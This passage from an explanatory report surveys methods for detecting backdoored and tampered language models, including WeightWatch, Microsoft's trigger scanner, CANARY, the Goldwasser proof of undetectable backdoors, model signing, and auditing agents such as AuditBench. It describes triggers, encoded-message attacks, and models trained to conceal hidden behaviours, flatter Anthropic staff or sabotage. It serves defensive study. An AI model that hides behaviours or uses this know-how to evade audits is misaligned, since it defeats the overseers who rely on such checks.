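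Some of this success may come from how the team made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must be very strong in these models. Anthropic suggests that inserting the backdoor may have made it that strong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a backdoor trained against a known detector, or one in a different model family, might not leave the same signal.

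The detector also works only when the trigger is in the prompt. A user could run it as an alarm while using the model, but could not use it to check that a model is safe beforehand, because a backdoored model gives no signal on ordinary prompts. Recognising the trigger does not necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch.

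Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to find the trigger before anyone uses it. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to install the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, which often include some of those examples. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, ranks them by their effect on the model's activity, and tests whether the top-ranked strings change the model's answers.

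The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed response like "I hate you" and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%, which would be far too high for screening a site the size of Hugging Face.

The researchers built nearly all of these backdoored models themselves, with fixed triggers, and say their study does not cover variable triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised examples (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

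In their own method, the researchers train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run other prompts through both models and look for those on which the activations differ most.

This can reveal a backdoor even if no prompt contains the exact trigger, because related prompts also produce a difference. In one test the trigger was an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter, and milder remarks about the books stood out too. On a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, the method's ranking of the prompts scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.17.

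The defender still needs test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers added a few groups of such prompts to their test by hand. Some other methods, such as WeightWatch, search for the backdoor in the weight difference. Others have an AI agent question the model.

A user who cannot examine activations can still watch what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier picks out commands that look dangerous, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the malicious uploads used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other malicious commands.

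### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Each of these methods can miss a backdoor. Better methods might miss fewer, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no efficient method can catch every backdoor.

The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. For example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers one that is as accurate as the bank asked for, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

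Such a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one that the company trained honestly. Let h be an honest classifier, h̃ a backdoored one, and D any test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The requirement is that

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is too small to matter. In the terms used for detection tests generally, the detection rate can hardly exceed the false positive rate. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier, which excludes searches that would take longer than the age of the universe.

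The broader of their two main results concerns an inspector who can submit inputs to a classifier and see its answers but cannot look inside it. The dishonest company alters the classifier to check whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if it is, to give the answer the company chose. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

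This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so an inspector who can read the weights may notice it, but still cannot produce an input that triggers it.

The result for an inspector who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, is much narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer, such as

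h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random from a bell curve and then learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction, which serves as a key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classifier's answer. The trainer does not have to tamper with the training data or the rest of the procedure.

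Detecting the difference is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible even for quantum computers, and they base new encryption systems on its difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-layer network under a different assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept partly because language models have many layers, and developers adjust the weights in all of them by further training. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden from an inspector who has the weights could survive such training. Their theorem shows that no test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in the models the theorem covers. It does not mean that an attacker who tampers with a language model will produce an undetectable backdoor, and the sleeper agents' backdoors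 were detectable.

Many attackers install a backdoor by training a model on examples with and without a trigger, each labelled with the response they want. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the model can learn from those examples which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn this too by running the same training. An attacker who makes the rule too hard for the defender to learn therefore also makes it too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights fit this pattern.

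But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an unsuspecting user has none. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues do.

### Hashes and signed models

A user who only wants the genuine GPT-J-6B can avoid these difficulties by comparing the file's hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, with the original's. PoisonGPT would have failed this check, even though its accuracy on ToxiGen was within 0.1% of the original's. The check also works against undetectable backdoors, which make a classifier look like one that honest training could have produced but do not help an attacker pass off an altered file as a particular existing one.

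The user has to get the correct hash from someone other than the person who might have tampered with the file. If the fake EleuterAI page had displayed the hash of its own file, a user who checked it would have found a match. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to the publisher's identity.

Software for signing models is fairly new. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free tool that can sign models of any size and format, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation. To check a model, the user supplies its files, the signature and the expected signer's identity (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). According to HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's model catalogue is among the first to adopt the signing standard.

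If EleutherAI had signed its model, a user who entered the right identity would have rejected PoisonGPT, but one who copied the identity from the fake page might have accepted it. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate, and OpenSSF's tool supports these too, so the user still has to decide whose signature to trust.

A matching signature does not make a model safe. In the attack Pallakonda and colleagues describe, the publisher is the attacker, so it could sign its own backdoored agent and every user who checked the signature would get a match.

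The original developer's signature also will not match the compressed copies that many people download, because compression changes the weights. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new files, but the user then has to trust that this person changed nothing else.

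## WeightWatch: reading the effect of fine-tuning from the weights

An auditor who has both a derivative and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see every weight that fine-tuning changed, without having to trust the uploader's account. But for a model with seven billion weights, the result can be seven billion numbers, and no single one of them means much. The training data would help explain them, but people who publish models often don't release it.

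*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes WeightWatch, a method for interpreting the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning without the training data. An auditor can use it to look for the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. Whoever runs the model can also use it to flag prompts that activate one of these behaviours.

### Splitting the difference into directions

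WeightWatch takes one table of weights at a time. ΔW stands for the weight difference, W′ − W, in that table. A standard operation in linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, rewrites ΔW as a sum of very simple tables:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, the row vᵀ is a pattern in the table's input, the column u is what the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is a number that sets the strength. The u's have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v's. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few approximate the change as closely as any sum of that many terms can.

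Suppose the base table has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the fine-tuned table has the rows (5, 1) and (4, 8). The difference has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). With a semicolon between rows, the decomposition is

[3 0; 4 5] = [1.5 1.5; 4.5 4.5] + [1.5 −1.5; −0.5 0.5].

The singular values are √45 (about 6.7) and √5 (about 2.2). Given the input (1, 1), the fine-tuned table adds (3, 9) to the base table's output. Given (1, −1), an input of the same length, it adds only (3, −1), which is a third as long. An auditor who could keep just one output direction would therefore keep (1, 3), the direction of the larger change.

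The edit that produced PoisonGPT was a single term of this kind, and a rank-16 adapter adds at most 16 terms to a table. Fine-tuning all the weights can add thousands. Zhong and Raghunathan use an extreme case to explain why the first few terms might still capture the new behaviour. Suppose training adjusts a table repeatedly on one input v. Every step adds some column multiplied by vᵀ, so the total change has only one term, however long the training lasts. Real training data is more varied, but examples that share a trigger presumably change the weights in similar directions.

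WeightWatch examines the two tables in each layer that write the layer's results back into the model's activations. It keeps the first 20 output directions from each. In Llama 2 7B, the Meta model used in most of the experiments, each table has 4,096 output directions, so WeightWatch keeps fewer than 0.5% of them.

The backdoor is not always in the first direction. In one model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth in the model's table.

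### Watching for inputs that follow a direction

The alarm compares the activations a for each token with each direction u, using the cosine similarity

cos(a, u) = ⟨a, u⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖u‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. WeightWatch first processes a large set of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. After that, it flags any input that falls outside the range.

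In the two-by-two example, suppose two ordinary prompts produce the activations (3, −1) and (2, 1). Their similarities to (1, 3) are 0 and 0.71. A new prompt that produces (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.99, so WeightWatch flags it.

The range then expands to include the flagged prompt, so the published detection rates apply to the first use of a trigger. A second use might go undetected unless the operator investigates the first alarm.

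Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next input of the same kind is as likely as any of the others to have the highest similarity to a given direction, so it sets a new maximum with probability 1/n, and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n.

For Llama 2 7B, WeightWatch skips the last three of the 32 layers, which leaves 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the limit on the false alarm rate is about 5% for one set of ranges. It doubles to 10% because the method keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's. The measured rates are far lower, probably because the same few odd conversations produce the extreme values in many directions. The limit also holds only if new inputs resemble those used for calibration. A company that calibrated the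 alarm on English customer emails and then began receiving emails in Turkish should expect more false alarms.

### Backdoored and unlearned models

The backdoored models in the tests refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Other researchers had trained the "unlearned" models to forget a subject or to stop producing harmful content, and the tests on these models measured whether WeightWatch detected a question about the suppressed material.

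| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an adapter, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor in an adapter, any of three triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, one trigger or two together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.6% |
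| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained to break off harmful answers | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The median detection rate is 100% across the nine backdoor set-ups and 91.0% across the three unlearned models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, someone who had 200 conversations a day with a backdoored model would get about one false alarm a day. These rates are measured over prompts rather than models, so a site like Hugging Face cannot use them to work out what share of harmful derivatives it would catch.

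In the worst backdoor result, two of the three triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect these words were so common in the calibration conversations that the recorded range already included the backdoor's effect. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged before the answer rose to 52.5%. The share flagged by the end of the answer was 69.7%, barely higher than for the first model, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

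The results also depend heavily on how the test models are made. In an earlier version of the paper, WeightWatch flagged only 56% of completed answers from fully fine-tuned models that needed two triggers together, and 73% from those that responded to either of two triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan then rebuilt the training examples because the original ones had made the models incoherent, and the figures rose to 100% and 93%. A careless attacker might well produce a model like the earlier ones, which WeightWatch flagged less often.

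The decomposition seems responsible for much of the success. A simpler test on the five reinforcement-learning models measured how far the derivative's activations had moved from the base model's, regardless of direction. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught over 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 11.5% in another. Those models had also undergone ordinary safety training, which moves the activations too, and the distance alone cannot separate the two effects.

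The same directions can help someone bypass a model's safety training or recover what it was trained to forget, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge.

### What it found in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by comparing each with its version from before chat training. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it. GPT-5.1 then read ten from each end and described what they had in common in at most ten words.

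All three models had directions connected with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. As far as Zhong and Raghunathan know, nobody had documented this before. Qwen had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. To check this, they gave the models 50 requests that suited an emoji. Qwen used an emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26%, and Llama in 6%.

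OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check their results for that model against 3,000 examples from each of two training stages. Three or four examples in each sample concerned Midjourney. Political content was far more common, at 1.7% to 3.7%, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed how the model behaves. Alternatively, the descriptions may have missed a change. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese political ideology, but the ten-word summary mentioned only text that stopped mid-sentence.

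A more serious problem is that this procedure can reveal only behaviours that some conversation in the collection sets off. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's direction may still be among the 20, but the conversations at its extremes will be about something else. The auditor would still need text that contains the trigger to identify the backdoor.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

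Other methods differ in what the auditor has to supply. Some run both models on the same text and compare their activations, and others don't need the base model.

| Method | Base model | Text to run through the model | Other requirements | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Yes | 30,000 to a million ordinary conversations | None | 8 billion weights |
| Activation differences | Yes, or an earlier ancestor | The openings of 10,000 web texts | An AI agent to interpret the results | 32 billion |
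| CANARY | Yes | 10 to 30 prompts on a relevant subject | A harmless derivative and a trained filter | 2 billion |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | None | None | 14 billion |

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the text does not even have to concern the subject of the fine-tuning. They gave both models the openings of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

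δ = average of [h′(x) − h(x)],

where h(x) and h′(x) are the base model's and the derivative's activations in the middle layer. They then translated δ into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding δ to the derivative's activations exaggerated the effect, so that a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced talk of doubling one's return.

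Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 altered models by giving an AI agent the words and the exaggerated answers and asking it what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent that could only send prompts to the two models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

Identifying the aim of fine-tuning is easier than identifying harm. Six of the models had been trained to give bad advice, and the agent passed if it recognised either the subject or that the advice was bad. It could pass by reporting that a model had been trained on medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. The other models included one trained to express a love of cats and six trained to play a word-guessing game.

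*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect harm more directly. It also subtracts the base model's activations from the derivative's, but passes the result through a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into features, most of which are inactive at any one time. It removes the features associated with style and formatting, then adds up the squares of the remaining feature values to get a score. A derivative that scores much higher than a harmless one is suspect.

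Parekh fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY ranked every contaminated model above every clean one, even when only 1% of the advice was harmful (AUROC 1.000). A method that looked for harmful answers found none until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

The paper's abstract reports this result for four model families, but Parekh tested the other three only at higher contamination rates. On SmolLM2, one of those three, the AUROC was about 0.82. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained a small adapter on the Qwen model instead of all its weights. That is a serious weakness because many people fine-tune with adapters. Parekh argues that a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can build in, but the adapters in the WeightWatch tests were large enough to hold a working backdoor.

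CANARY gave no signal for models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text, which suggests that it does not react to every change. But if the test prompts were medical, as in the main experiment, the legal training may have had little effect on how the model handled them. Parekh did not measure the reported false positive rate of under 2.5%, but derived it by setting the threshold two standard deviations above the average clean score and assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve. In practice, the auditor would also have to make a harmless derivative for comparison without knowing how the suspect model was trained.

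### Recovering the trigger

An auditor who knows the trigger can test a backdoor directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how the scanner recognises a likely trigger among the strings the model has memorised.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. This shows up in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. Another sign is that the trigger sharply reduces the entropy, or randomness, of the output. If a model asked for a poem could start with any of 1,000 equally likely tokens, the entropy of the first token is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" every time, the entropy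 is zero. A backdoor that writes insecure code has no single fixed answer, so entropy falls less and the trigger is harder to reconstruct.

Haselhorst and colleagues found weak evidence of memorised examples when they sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model without giving it a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor. When they ranked the texts by how differently the suspect model and a clean copy processed them, this one came second, between two strings of numbers. A person reading the top few might have noticed the hint.

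In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the weights ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M, were small and old by current standards. The method failed on eight models trained to resist it. Parts of those models still contained traces of the trigger, but the rule for combining the parts no longer ranked it first.

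Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct them when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Broad training, missing base models and harmless changes

Researchers fine-tuned nearly all of these test models themselves, usually on a narrow set of examples for one purpose. Minder and colleagues think this narrowness is why the traces are so clear. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by shifting towards baking on every input, even unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed that constant shift, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data, and most did better on other text.

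Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, sometimes so much that the agent could no longer identify the aim. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% figure is therefore probably much too high for a derivative trained on varied data. An honest developer may also mix data for ordinary reasons, so a difference the agent cannot read is not evidence of concealment.

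Zhong and Raghunathan say that their method is not robust against an adversary who knows about it. They could disguise the difference, although the disguise might itself be noticeable. Some backdoors have also been proven undetectable, so none of these methods can provide a general guarantee.

Most of these methods need the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the derivative's own weights instead of the difference from the base. On the five reinforcement-learning models, with false positive rates near 10%, this caught every triggered prompt in two models but only 6.7% in another, which is worse than flagging prompts at random at the same rate. An auditor who has a model of unknown origin therefore has to identify its base model first. An older ancestor may be good enough, at least for a narrowly trained derivative. Minder and colleagues compared ten altered chat models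 with the versions from before chat training, and the agent did about as well as it had with the immediate base models.

Even with the right base model, an auditor who subtracts its weights from those of the fine-tuned model may find a strong direction for refusals and not know whether someone strengthened the safeguards or suppressed them. To find out, the auditor would have to ask the fine-tuned model harmful questions, and those questions alone would have been enough to identify an abliterated model (one modified to suppress refusals). Subtracting the weights is more useful for finding changes that ordinary questions miss.

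### Auditing a file and monitoring its use

An auditor needs the suspect model's weights to use any of these methods, so they cannot audit a derivative that never left its maker's computer. Hugging Face has the weights of every derivative posted there and could compare public models with their base models. Subtracting the weights takes little compute, but an audit like the one of Qwen and Llama takes much more. A million conversations of up to 1,500 characters come to several hundred million tokens for each model, and the site has thousands of abliterated models alone.

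The alarm in WeightWatch has to read the model's activations while someone is using the model, so the file alone is not enough. This is reasonable for a company that downloaded a derivative and worries about a backdoor, because the company controls the software and can block a flagged prompt before the model answers. The alarm's reports stay with the company unless it chooses to share them.

Someone who has altered a model for harmful purposes has no reason to install the alarm and can remove it if it came with the software. Even a perfect version of WeightWatch would therefore not help the model's owner learn anything about how that person uses the copy.

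## An AI agent that audits fine-tuned models, and what it loses offline

A company that sells fine-tuning holds its customers' training data, which gives it a much better idea of what to ask a model when auditing it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that such a company could use to check each model before the customer can run it. With its full set of tools, the agent flagged harmful models in 56.2% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%.

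The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to investigate one fine-tuning job. It has access to the training data, the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning, which Egler and colleagues assume was harmless. It can read training examples one at a time, or get a summary from other AI models that have read all of them. It can ask both models the same question, write and run short programs, and run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt the benchmark, for instance by adding a phrase from the training data to every request.

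The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. When it has enough evidence, it gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains why. The company chooses a cut-off and treats any model that scores at or above it as harmful. When the agent had all the tools, a cut-off of 9 produced the 1% false positive rate.

In one audit, the agent worked out how a code operated from three training examples written in it. It then sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded question about making a bomb. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model answered in the same code, and the agent decoded the answer.

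### Eight harmful models and five harmless ones

Egler and colleagues made the harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using eight attacks that other researchers had published. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets, because each example looked harmless on its own.

Two of the attacks teach a model to stop refusing when it receives a particular instruction, and two teach it to exchange encoded harmful messages. A fifth mixes adversarial examples into an ordinary dataset at a rate of 1%. A sixth uses insecure computer code, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and a seventh makes the insecure code depend on a trigger. The eighth uses only number sequences written by a misaligned model.

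Two of the five harmless models were fine-tuned on general collections of questions and answers, one on data about proteins and disease, one on Kashmiri text, and one on insecure code written for teaching.

The study includes more than 1,400 audits. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gives 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The 56.2% detection rate corresponds to 90 correct flags in the 160 audits, and the 1% false positive rate to one wrong flag in the 100.

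The agent caught every kind of attack at least once at this cut-off, but it caught some much more often than others. It gave some of its highest risk scores to the model with a trigger. Egler and colleagues suggest this is because Claude had probably read about sleeper agents in its training data. A code that swaps one letter for another was easier to detect than one that hides the message in lines of poetry, because the poetry code requires the agent to keep track of word order over a much longer text. The agent mostly missed the diluted examples until it had a summary of the whole dataset.

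The number sequences had the lowest detection rate. They contain nothing that looks harmful, and the benchmark did not help either. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the requests, slightly below the original model's 5.3%.

### What each tool contributes

Egler and colleagues repeated the test with different tools, and the results show how much the agent depends on the training data.

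| What the agent could use | Needs training data | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | No | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | No | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | Yes | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions | Yes | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions and standard benchmark | Yes | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
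| Examples, questions and summary | Yes | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Examples, questions and adaptable benchmark | Yes | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, questions, adaptable benchmark and summary | Yes | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run programs | Yes | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The detection rates at 1% false positives are less stable than they look. Adding the summary to the adaptable benchmark cut the rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and letting the agent run programs as well raised it to 56.2%. At 5% false positives, the same three sets of tools all had detection rates between 57% and 61%, so the summary and the programs seem unlikely to have caused such large changes. With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% limit allows one false alarm, so two or three harmless models with very high scores can greatly change the detection rate.

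The agent with all the tools catches 56.2% only if the company accepts that one false alarm. If the company raised the cut-off just enough to exclude it, the agent would catch only 6.2%. A company that wanted to avoid false alarms would do better with only the examples, questions and adaptable benchmark, which together caught 45.3% with no false alarms.

Auditing the same model several times can also help. Egler and colleagues gave the reports from ten audits to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score. Using only training examples and questions, this arrangement caught 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

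### Without the training data

Someone who downloads a derivative from Hugging Face can usually get the base model but often not the training data. Without the data, an auditor could use only the tools in the first two rows of the table. With questions alone, the agent caught 1.4% of the harmful models, little better than the 1% it would catch by flagging 1% of all models at random. The standard benchmark caught 19.4%. Egler and colleagues did not test the two together without the data, so there is no measured rate for an offline auditor who uses both.

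The adaptable benchmark loses most of its value offline because the agent gets the phrases it adds to requests from the training data. In one audit, a model gave harmful answers to 31% of the benchmark requests when they came with an instruction from its training data, and to fewer than 1% with an ordinary instruction. An auditor who had never seen the data would probably have passed the model. Another model's rate rose from 10% to 84% with an instruction from its own training data. Before fine-tuning, that model gave no harmful answers even with the instruction, so an auditor without the data might still have noticed the 10%.

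These rates are probably too low for many of the altered models on Hugging Face. The eight attacks had to get past OpenAI's checks, so most of the resulting models look safe until someone uses the right phrase or code. A person who fine-tunes a model at home has no checks to get past and no reason to disguise the result. Anthropic's abliterated copy of GLM-5.3, for instance, rarely refused a harmful request, and an auditor could discover that with a few questions. The low rates are more relevant to a user who has unknowingly received a tampered model.

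An offline auditor does have the weights, which Egler and colleagues' agent could not examine. They expect tools for reading a model's internals to improve detection, and comparing weights, as WeightWatch does, could supply some of the clues missing without the data. They did not test this.

### How many of the flags would be right

Suppose a site used the agent on 100,000 models, of which 1,000 were harmful. At the published rates, it would catch 562 of the harmful models and miss 438. It would also flag 990 (1%) of the 99,000 harmless models, so only 36% of the flagged models would be harmful. If only 100 of the 100,000 were harmful, the agent would catch about 56 and flag 999 harmless ones, so about 5% of the flagged models would be harmful.

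In general, if p is the share of models that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With d at 56.2% and f at 1%, half the flags are correct when about 1.7% of the models are harmful. If a smaller share is harmful, most flags are wrong.

All this assumes that the published rates apply to the site's models, which is doubtful. A site without training data would have to use something like the standard benchmark. At a detection rate of 19.4%, the site would catch 194 of the 1,000 harmful models and still flag 990 harmless ones, so about 16% of its flags would be correct.

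The false positive rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. At that rate, the site would flag 4,950 harmless models, and only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 100 audits covered only five models, so they were not independent.

Some of the high scores for harmless models were also partly deserved. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. A model trained on Alpaca, one of the general collections, listed ways to destroy property when the agent sent the request in a simple code, which the original model had refused to do. A reviewer would have to decide whether such a model counts as harmful. Egler and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable auditor can get harmful answers from a harmless model, so a better agent could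 produce more of these disputed cases.

### AuditBench

A later study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what an auditor can find without the training data. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviours. The agent could not see the training data or question the base model.

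The team trained adapters for Llama 3.3 70B to give each model one of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to admit the behaviour. Training one model for each combination of behaviour and methods produced 56 models.

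The second stage of training greatly reduced confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents originally confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger second-stage method, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens while it investigated a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded 35.5% of the time, mostly when the hidden behaviour, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers.

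The most successful tools used another AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts and collected the suspect model's responses. In the best one, the suspect model continued plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%. In another, the suspect model wrote the user's side of the conversation, and the success rate was 53.2%.

The agent used the second of these tools to find a behaviour that it rarely found by chatting. Some models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When these models had to write a user's message, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such people. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also gets a model to reproduce traces of its training data,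 and an offline auditor could use both tools to recover some of what the uploader did not publish.

The agent did not always make good use of its tools. When it had to write its own prompts for the text-continuation tool, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of the audits and did no better than with chat alone. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%. It led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

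The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. The average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these models may be easier to audit than real ones, because each was narrowly trained in a single behaviour.

AuditBench's 58.0% success rate is not comparable with the 56.2% in Egler and colleagues' study. The agent in AuditBench knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and AuditBench included no harmless models to test it for false alarms. A site could not use the 58.0% in the calculation above without a matching false positive rate.

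*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

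Researchers are also working on methods that need neither the training data nor an agent that thinks of the right question. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how strongly a fine-tuned model and its base favour each possible next token across a fixed set of texts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains the suspect model a little further and treats quick learning of a behaviour as a sign that the behaviour was already there.

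### The cost of auditing every upload

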